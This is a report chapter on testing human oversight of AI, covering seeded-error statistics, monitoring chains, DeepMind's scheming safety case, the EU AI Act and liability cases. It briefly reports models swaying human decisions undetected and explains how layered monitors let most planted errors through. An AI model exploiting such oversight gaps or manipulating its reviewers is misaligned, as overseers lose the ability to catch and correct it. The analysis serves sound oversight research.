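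*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system and gives the number of failure-free trials needed for three such claims. The other columns follow from the same mathematics.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Errors needed if operators catch all | Errors needed if they miss one | Cases needed for the first column if the machine fails once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
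| Operators miss fewer than 10% | 29 | 46 | About 29,000 |
| Operators miss fewer than 1% | 299 | 473 | About 299,000 |
| Operators miss fewer than 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 | About 3 million |

A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of errors, all caught, to get the highest miss rate still plausible.

Testers seed errors to save operators' time, as the last column shows. At 30 seconds a case, 29,000 cases take an operator about 240 hours. If the tester makes the machine wrong on one case in ten, 290 cases are enough, which takes less than two and a half hours. To make the claim separately for slight and bad errors, the tester needs 29 of each.

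Requiring a perfect score on the 29-error test would fail a team that truly misses only 1% of errors about one time in four. Using 46 errors and allowing one miss raises that team's chance of passing from 75% to 92%. The tester has to choose the number of permitted misses in advance, because adding errors until the result looks good invalidates the calculation.

Judging by the catch rates in earlier sections, many teams will fall far short of these standards. An organisation that wants to estimate its catch rate, rather than prove that it is high, needs to calculate the number of test errors differently. If the rate is around 60%, it needs about 92 errors to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points either way, and about 370 to estimate it to within 5 points.

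All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent. Thirty operators who each see ten errors provide 300 judgments, but one inattentive operator may miss several errors, so the judgments are not independent. If the correlation between judgments by the same person is 0.1, the 300 are worth about as much as 158 independent ones. If everyone sees the same ten errors, the result also depends heavily on whether those ten happen to be hard.

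The test must also use errors that an inattentive operator would often miss. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) analyses tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models, and shows that a test is informative only if safe and unsafe models would give different results. The same applies to operators. Suppose an attentive operator catches 95% of glaring errors and an inattentive one catches 90%. Catching one of these errors is little evidence that an operator is attentive. Now suppose the attentive operator also catches 95% of some subtler errors, but the inattentive one catches only 30%. Catching three of these in a row is about as strong evidence of attentiveness as catching 64 glaring errors in a row.

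### Why a trial can flatter or understate the pair

Seeding errors makes a trial practical but changes how people behave. In the simulated baggage search described earlier, people missed targets four times as often when targets were rare. If the same ratio applied here, a team that missed 10% of the errors in a trial would miss 40% at work. Frequent errors can also make operators distrust the machine and reject more of its right answers. A seeded trial may therefore overstate both the catch rate and the wrong-override rate.

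People may take more care than usual when they know someone is watching, although most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command despite knowing they were taking part in an evaluation. Still, if a hospital announces that it is testing whether its radiologists notice AI errors, they will know to look for those errors.

Trials are also usually short. An afternoon's trial can reveal the effects of tiredness, but not of fading skills or the growing leniency that Yu and colleagues found in code reviewers over months. A short trial can also underestimate how well the operator and machine would perform together, if the operator has had no time to learn where the machine tends to fail or would normally have more information about each case.

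The best check on these distortions is to keep planting errors at a low rate during ordinary work. Operators can know about the programme without knowing which cases contain planted errors. If they caught 80% of the planted errors in the trial but catch 50% at work, the organisation should use the 50% figure, whatever the reason for the difference.

### What to record in use

Four measures cover most of what an organisation needs to know, but each can mislead if it stands alone.

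| Measure | How it can mislead | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on seeded errors | Planted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones | Natural errors that came to light later |
| Override rate | It is low with a good machine and with an absent operator | The machine's error rate, and the share of overrides that were right |
| Time per decision | A quick decision may be expert or careless, and a slow one may be an unattended screen | The catch rate at that speed |
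| Later outcomes | They arrive late, and many errors never come to light | A random audit of cases the operator accepted |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its work. The number of decisions needed to detect this depends on how often the machine fails. If it fails 1% of the time, an operator who catches 60% of the failures would go 500 decisions without an override only about 5% of the time. If it fails 0.1% of the time, a run without overrides has to reach 5,000 decisions to be equally unlikely.

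A normal override rate doesn't prove that the operator is paying attention either. The operator in the earlier break-even example made 1,095 overrides in 100,000 decisions by a machine that failed 1% of the time, and 600 of those overrides corrected an error. An operator who overrode the same number of decisions at random would correct about 11 errors and turn 1,084 right answers into wrong ones. The organisation can distinguish the two operators only by checking whether their overrides were right.

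Review times are most useful for detecting decisions made too fast for anyone to have made them properly. If a competent reviewer needs at least 20 seconds to read a case, a log full of three-second approvals is a clear warning. Faster work is not necessarily worse, however, as people using Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new interface showed.

Later outcomes come closest to measuring what everyone cares about, but they include only the errors that someone discovers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies record, for a sample of AI-generated work, what kind of review it had, how much AI helped with the review, when defects were found and how severe they were. A rise in defects found after review could mean that the reviewers are getting worse, that the machine is getting worse, or that people are searching harder. When humans and AI produce work together, it is also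 difficult to say which of them caused a defect.

Joint failures are the most likely to stay hidden, because nobody has a reason to reopen a case on which the machine and the operator agreed. Random audits can find them. If joint failures make up 0.4% of accepted cases, an auditor who judges 750 randomly chosen accepted cases without seeing the earlier answers will find three on average.

Seeded errors give much quicker feedback. In the company with 20 developers who each see two planted commands a day, a month of 20 working days produces 800 results, enough to estimate a catch rate near 60% to within about 3 points. A single developer's 40 results leave a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Seeded errors can therefore show that the team's catch rate is falling, but they are a poor basis for ranking its members.

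Where software filters cases before a person sees them, the organisation has to plant errors ahead of the software to test the whole chain. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Apollo Research's Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automatic monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of its AI agents' activity each week, and that people review about 50. Suppose that the monitors flag 80% of planted errors, further filtering passes 10% of those to a person, and the person recognises 90% of the errors they receive. A test of the reviewer alone would show a 90% catch rate, but the whole chain catches only about 7% of the planted errors.

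Someone other than the operator or the operator's manager should collect these figures, because both have a reason to want good results. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone watches the combined results over days or weeks and can have the machine retrained or the work reorganised. Monitoring is of little use unless the person watching the combined results can get such changes made.

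### Human oversight in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones, so a reviewer can see which evidence supports each and what would happen to the argument if one were false. Many safety cases for AI include a claim that people will notice and stop dangerous behaviour.

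Google DeepMind's case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro depended on such a claim. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and some knowledge of its own situation to do so, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked both. It set the stealth requirement that high because it assumed that ordinary oversight stops nearly all human employees from causing severe harm, and that oversight of AI would be comparable.

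Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining the argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) conclude that the human-oversight baseline was "asserted, not demonstrated". They give five grounds:

- The case did not say who would review the AI's work, what they could stop or how quickly.
- It offered no worked examples or data showing that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm.
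- AI can work faster than people and on a larger scale, and many copies can share the same fault.
- Commercial pressure and growing trust are likely to weaken oversight in practice.
- Reviewers are subject to automation bias, fatigue and manipulation. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

The reviewers cite two counterexamples to the second point: the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a faulty software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Both were accidents that required no stealth, so they are weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage, but they undermine the broad premise that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm.

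DeepMind had already listed several of these weaknesses, and the reviewers praise how openly it set out its argument. They could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or published it only as research, and they applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision. That may be unfair to a research paper, but it is the right standard for anyone who wants to copy the argument.

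The remedy is to replace "a human reviews the output" with a claim that a test could refute. A hospital might claim that radiologists using version 4 of its software, at up to 15 scans an hour, catch at least half of the cancers the software misses. If they catch 60 of 100 of those cancers in a suitable test, the lower 95% confidence bound is about 51%, which supports the claim. If they catch 55, the bound is about 46%, so the claim remains unproven. The hospital should also use the bound, not the measured rate, when it calculates joint failures.

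Srivastava would give human oversight credit only on evidence of this kind, from seeded errors at a realistic workload, including how often reviewers intervene wrongly. The method has four levels of assurance for any safeguard:

1. It exists.
2. Someone has reviewed its design.
3. Tests have shown that it meets a standard set in advance.
4. An independent party has verified those tests.

A safeguard against severe or irreversible harm must reach at least the third level. If the reviewer cannot block or reverse the machine's action, the claim of oversight counts as refuted. Srivastava has not tested whether the method leads to better decisions, but the basic rule is sound. Until an organisation has evidence of how many errors its operators catch, it should check whether the safety case still holds if they catch none.

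Test results can also become invalid when the model changes. Under Srivastava's default rules, a major change invalidates any result that depends critically on the model, while a minor change requires a retest. A catch rate clearly depends on the model. The rules do not yet cover a long series of small patches, which is how many AI products change.

### How nuclear plants validate control rooms

Nuclear engineers already test people and equipment as one system. In integrated system validation, crews of plant operators work through normal operations and emergencies in a full-scale control room simulator, including scenarios in which instruments or automatic systems fail. The testers set the acceptance criteria beforehand and measure the crew's workload and situation awareness as well as what happens to the simulated plant. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a slide on the website of the US Nuclear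 Regulatory Commission, likewise recommends that AI developers test the joint human-AI system and examine its effects on human performance during development.

Simulator time and qualified crews are scarce, so a validation can include only a few runs. If five crews each handle an emergency correctly, the result rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 45%. Validation is therefore better at revealing design problems, such as an alarm that several crews misread, than at proving that failures are rare. Engineers have to support it with task analysis, training, and protective systems that do not depend on the crew.

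Designers of AI systems can copy the realistic setting, the deliberate equipment failures and the criteria fixed in advance. They can often test more cases, because a hospital can show its radiologists hundreds of seeded errors for less than the cost of a few days in a reactor simulator. But a control room may keep much the same design for years after validation, while an AI supplier may replace the model within months, so the hospital has to budget for repeating the test.

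## Meeting legal duties and assigning responsibility

The EU has detailed rules on human oversight, but they mostly concern what an operator must be able to do, and the most important ones do not apply yet. A hospital that has measured how many of the machine's errors its radiologists catch has stronger evidence of oversight than EU law explicitly requires.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act places duties on providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, which use it in their work. Its oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The oversight duties therefore affect radiologists much more than drivers or programmers, because cars and aircraft come mainly under their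 own sectors' rules and an ordinary coding agent is not on the high-risk list.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The table's right-hand column lists suggested evidence that would show whether each duty is working, and is not part of the Act.

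| What the Act requires | Who is responsible | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output and notice malfunctions | Provider | Share of seeded errors that they catch |
| Overseers can stay aware of automation bias | Provider | Their accuracy with and without the machine's advice |
| Overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output | Provider | Overrides that changed the outcome |
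| Overseers can bring the system to a safe stop | Provider | Timed drills |
| Overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Deployer | Catch rate at the normal workload |
| The deployer monitors the system and suspends it if it may present a risk | Deployer | Past suspensions, and how quickly each one happened |

The duty on automation bias is the weakest of these, because people can know about the bias and still follow wrong advice, as the trials with AI-trained physicians showed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the duty is hard to enforce. An inspector can easily check that the manual contains a warning, but can't easily check whether radiologists remember it when they are tired.

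The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check helps, but probably less than it seems to, because the software selects faces that look alike and both people compare the same two pictures, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will wrongly confirm only 4%. With shared mistakes, the figure would be higher.

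Deployers must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. A hospital has such a reason if it plants errors and sees its catch rate fall by half, but if it never measures the rate, it may not have one and could continue using the system without obviously breaking the rule. Providers could close this gap by including a minimum catch rate in the instructions, along with a way to measure it.

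### When these duties apply

Neither article applies yet. The duties for the listed uses were due to take effect in August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit assessment.
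- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as software that reads mammograms.

The amendments left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but they relaxed a separate duty that covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support this.

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can go on selling identical ones. A private clinic could therefore buy a mammography tool in 2029 that never had to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. It will be hard to decide when a series of small software updates amounts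 to a significant change, since any one of them could alter how operators behave.

Organisations that want to prepare can already use a guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI agency, AESIA. The European Commission is due to issue guidelines on both articles.

### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

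The EU's highest court has made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign off on every result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans.

According to CJEU (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and wanted some of it erased. The company told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to reveal how it weighted the data, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not have the information.

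The judges in Luxembourg rejected SCHUFA's defence. According to National Law Review, they ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to the judgment as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. A company that supplies a score therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just because a person at another company has the final say.

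The court did not find that SCHUFA had violated the GDPR, although Chiodo and colleagues write that it had. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the court sent the case back to the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role, whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions for a lawful automated decision.

The reasoning could extend well beyond credit. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner issued an opinion on what it means for AI and compared credit scores with AI systems that prepare decisions for people to make, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. An AI that ranks job applicants might be in the same position as SCHUFA if recruiters almost always reject the people it ranks lowest.

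### What makes a human review more than formal

European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The British regulator, in guidance that Chiodo and colleagues cite, also expects the reviewer to weigh and interpret the machine's output before applying it to anyone.

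An organisation needs a way to show that its reviewers judge cases for themselves. It can have other reviewers decide some of the same cases without seeing the machine's output. Suppose a bank's staff refuse 98 of 100 low-scoring applicants when they see the scores. If equally qualified colleagues who don't see the scores refuse 96, the applications were probably weak and the score made little difference. If they refuse only 60, the score is deciding many of the cases. The first group's rate of agreement with the machine is the same either way, so it cannot show whether they are relying on the score. A court would not have to accept this comparison, but it is much better evidence than a signature on every file.

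Records can also help if they show what the reviewer thought before seeing the machine's answer. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, suggests that judges enter their reasoning before seeing a risk score, and that the software prompt them to resolve any disagreement. Kasneci and Kasneci want operators to justify decisions in their own words. The experiments in which people judged a case before seeing the machine's answer had mixed results, so neither step is certain to improve decisions. But reasoning that a judge wrote beforehand would at least let an auditor see when the score changed the judge's mind.

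Chiodo and colleagues propose that the machine ask the reviewer questions along the way, such as whether an applicant's postcode is relevant. They think this design could have kept SCHUFA outside Article 22. But they acknowledge that a bank could answer every question by a fixed rule. The process would then be as automatic as before, so the number of questions is poor evidence of a real review.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

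Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, they assume people can do things that research suggests they can't, such as reliably noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Second, because of this, they make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. An agency can buy a questionable system, promise that an official will check its output, and blame the official when something goes wrong.

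Green proposes placing the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and present evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. Without evidence that officials catch the algorithm's errors, the agency could not count on them as a safeguard.

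Htin agrees that people often cannot do what oversight laws require, and warns that a law that requires an impossible task can make a breach almost inevitable. But Htin thinks placing a legal duty on the companies that build and use the system can force better design. Htin uses the Learned Hand formula, an American legal test for negligence. A party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

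The formula treats design changes differently from demands for more vigilance. Suppose a confusing alert creates a 3% chance each year of an accident costing $20 million, and a redesign would reduce the chance to 1%. The redesign prevents an expected loss of $400,000 a year, so a company that refuses to spend $100,000 a year on it is negligent. Telling the operator to concentrate harder costs almost nothing, but it is no substitute for the redesign if it barely changes the chance of an accident. Htin points out that if an AI finds tumours from patterns no human can see, the burden of having a doctor verify its findings is effectively infinite. It then makes little sense to call the doctor negligent for not verifying them.

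Htin would treat a deployer as negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the work for human abilities or training the person on how the system fails. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, also eases the victim's burden of proof when a product is technically very complex.

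The defence Htin offers developers is the weak point, because risk-management standards mostly prescribe processes. A developer could document every step without establishing that any operator catches errors. A certificate would then give the same false assurance that Green attributes to oversight by an official. The defence would be more convincing if it required developers to measure how often operators catch errors.

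Green's proposal and Article 14 could lead to similar results if authorities interpret the article strictly. A provider could then sell a system for high-risk uses only if it showed that people can oversee the system effectively. But for most uses on the Act's list, providers assess their own systems and need no outside approval beforehand. Public bodies must describe their oversight measures in an impact assessment, but a description is not the evidence that Green wants. The reply to Green is therefore right about what a duty of effective oversight could achieve, but the actual result will depend on what inspectors and courts accept as proof.

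### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

Htin gives the example of social workers who use software to predict which children are at risk. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child comes to harm, and for the bias if they follow the software and it turns out to be biased. Operators in this position have a personal reason to choose the mistake that is easier to defend, even if it does more harm.

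Two fatal crashes involving standby drivers, the Uber crash in Tempe and a 2019 Tesla crash in Key Largo, Florida, led to very different results. In Key Largo, a driver using Autopilot dropped his phone and was reaching for it when the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed a young woman standing beside the parked vehicle and seriously injured her boyfriend.

| | Uber, Tempe | Tesla, Key Largo |
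|---|---|---|
| Driver | Pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation | Settled with the victims; the jury put 67% of the fault on him |
| Company | Settled with the victim's family; prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges | The jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla, which it ordered to pay about $243 million |

The Uber case partly fits Elish's idea. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide before the plea deal, while Uber, which had designed the handover and rarely checked on its drivers, faced no charges. Htin notes that Uber reached a civil settlement with the family, so Chiodo and colleagues go too far when they write that the law failed to hold Uber accountable in any way.

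The Uber driver also had more control than the term "crumple zone" suggests, since the NTSB thought an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Htin calls her streaming of a television show a natural result of passive monitoring, which makes people seek stimulation. Boredom may explain why she was tempted, but choosing to watch a show is different from trying to stay alert and failing. It seems fairest to say that she deserved some blame and that the criminal case left out Uber's share. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her conduct against the company's.

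A jury did make that comparison in the Florida case, and in August 2025 it decided that Tesla shared responsibility even though the driver had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator. Tesla's third of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver alone and said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

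The verdict shows that a company cannot always avoid liability by blaming the driver, even when the driver was clearly careless. But it is one jury's decision, and the driver still received most of the blame. The kind of proceeding probably explains much of the difference between the two cases. A criminal court decides whether the accused committed a crime, and another party's mistakes may do little to reduce their guilt. A civil court can divide the fault, and victims have good reason to sue the party that can pay. An operator's main legal risk may therefore be criminal charges, while the company's is claims for damages.

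Gaube and colleagues recommend explicitly assigning oversight tasks and responsibilities to the people involved, from the operator to the developers and compliance staff. This should happen before an accident, while operators can still refuse duties they lack the time or power to carry out.

### Explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it

Chiodo and colleagues argue that a trade-off between the two aims is unavoidable. In their trivial-monitoring and endpoint-action setups, the person acts once at the end, so their contribution is fairly easy to identify, but the machine's work before that point may be completely opaque. In an involved interaction, a record of the machine's questions and the person's answers helps explain how the machine reached the result. But responsibility is harder to assign, because each answer influences the next question and each question influences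 how the person thinks about the case.

Even with a log, an investigator may be unable to establish what caused a wrong decision. Suppose a loan system asks an officer ten questions and then wrongly refuses the loan. The investigator can rerun the software with one of the logged answers changed, but if the software then asks a different question, nobody knows how the officer would have answered it.

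Chiodo and colleagues suggest a solution from British cases about mesothelioma, a deadly cancer caused by asbestos. Some workers had been exposed by several employers, and doctors could not tell whose asbestos had caused the disease. The courts held employers liable for materially increasing the risk, and sometimes divided the damages in proportion to how long each had exposed the worker. Parliament later allowed victims to recover the full amount from one employer, which could then seek contributions from the others. In a human-in-the-loop system, the parties that increased the risk might include an employer that overworked its operators and a developer that trained its model on badly biased data.

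The comparison is more useful for justifying shared responsibility than for deciding each party's share. Courts can count years of exposure, but they have no similar way to measure how much a confusing screen and a tired operator each added to the risk.

Critics would probably answer that the trade-off is avoidable because responsibility need not depend on tracing each cause. The law can make the bank responsible in advance for its lending process, whichever of the ten questions went wrong, much as it already makes employers liable for their employees' mistakes. They could add that simple setups only appear to make responsibility clear. The last person to touch the controls is easy to identify, but in a moral crumple zone that person should not bear all the blame. Chiodo and colleagues also warn against making operators scapegoats.

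The critics have the better argument about compensation, where it matters most that someone who can pay is liable. The trade-off is still a problem for criminal cases, which require proof of what an individual did, and for engineers who need to know which part of the process to fix. Designers should decide beforehand who is responsible for the result, and should not avoid giving the operator a more involved role just to keep blame simple.

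### Governments and human control in late 2026

Governments are now discussing human control on a much larger scale. On 30 November, Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

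Nine days earlier, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva had agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat (2026), in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, reports that experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

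Neither initiative has yet produced an agreed definition of effective control. Other countries still have to negotiate the proposed British compact, and the weapons experts still have to write their text. Both could easily end up requiring only that a person approve certain actions. Some of the Patriot crews in Iraq would have met that requirement, because they had the right to refuse and still confirmed attacks on wrongly identified targets. A useful definition would also specify how much time and information the person must have, and how a government should test whether its operators refuse when they should.
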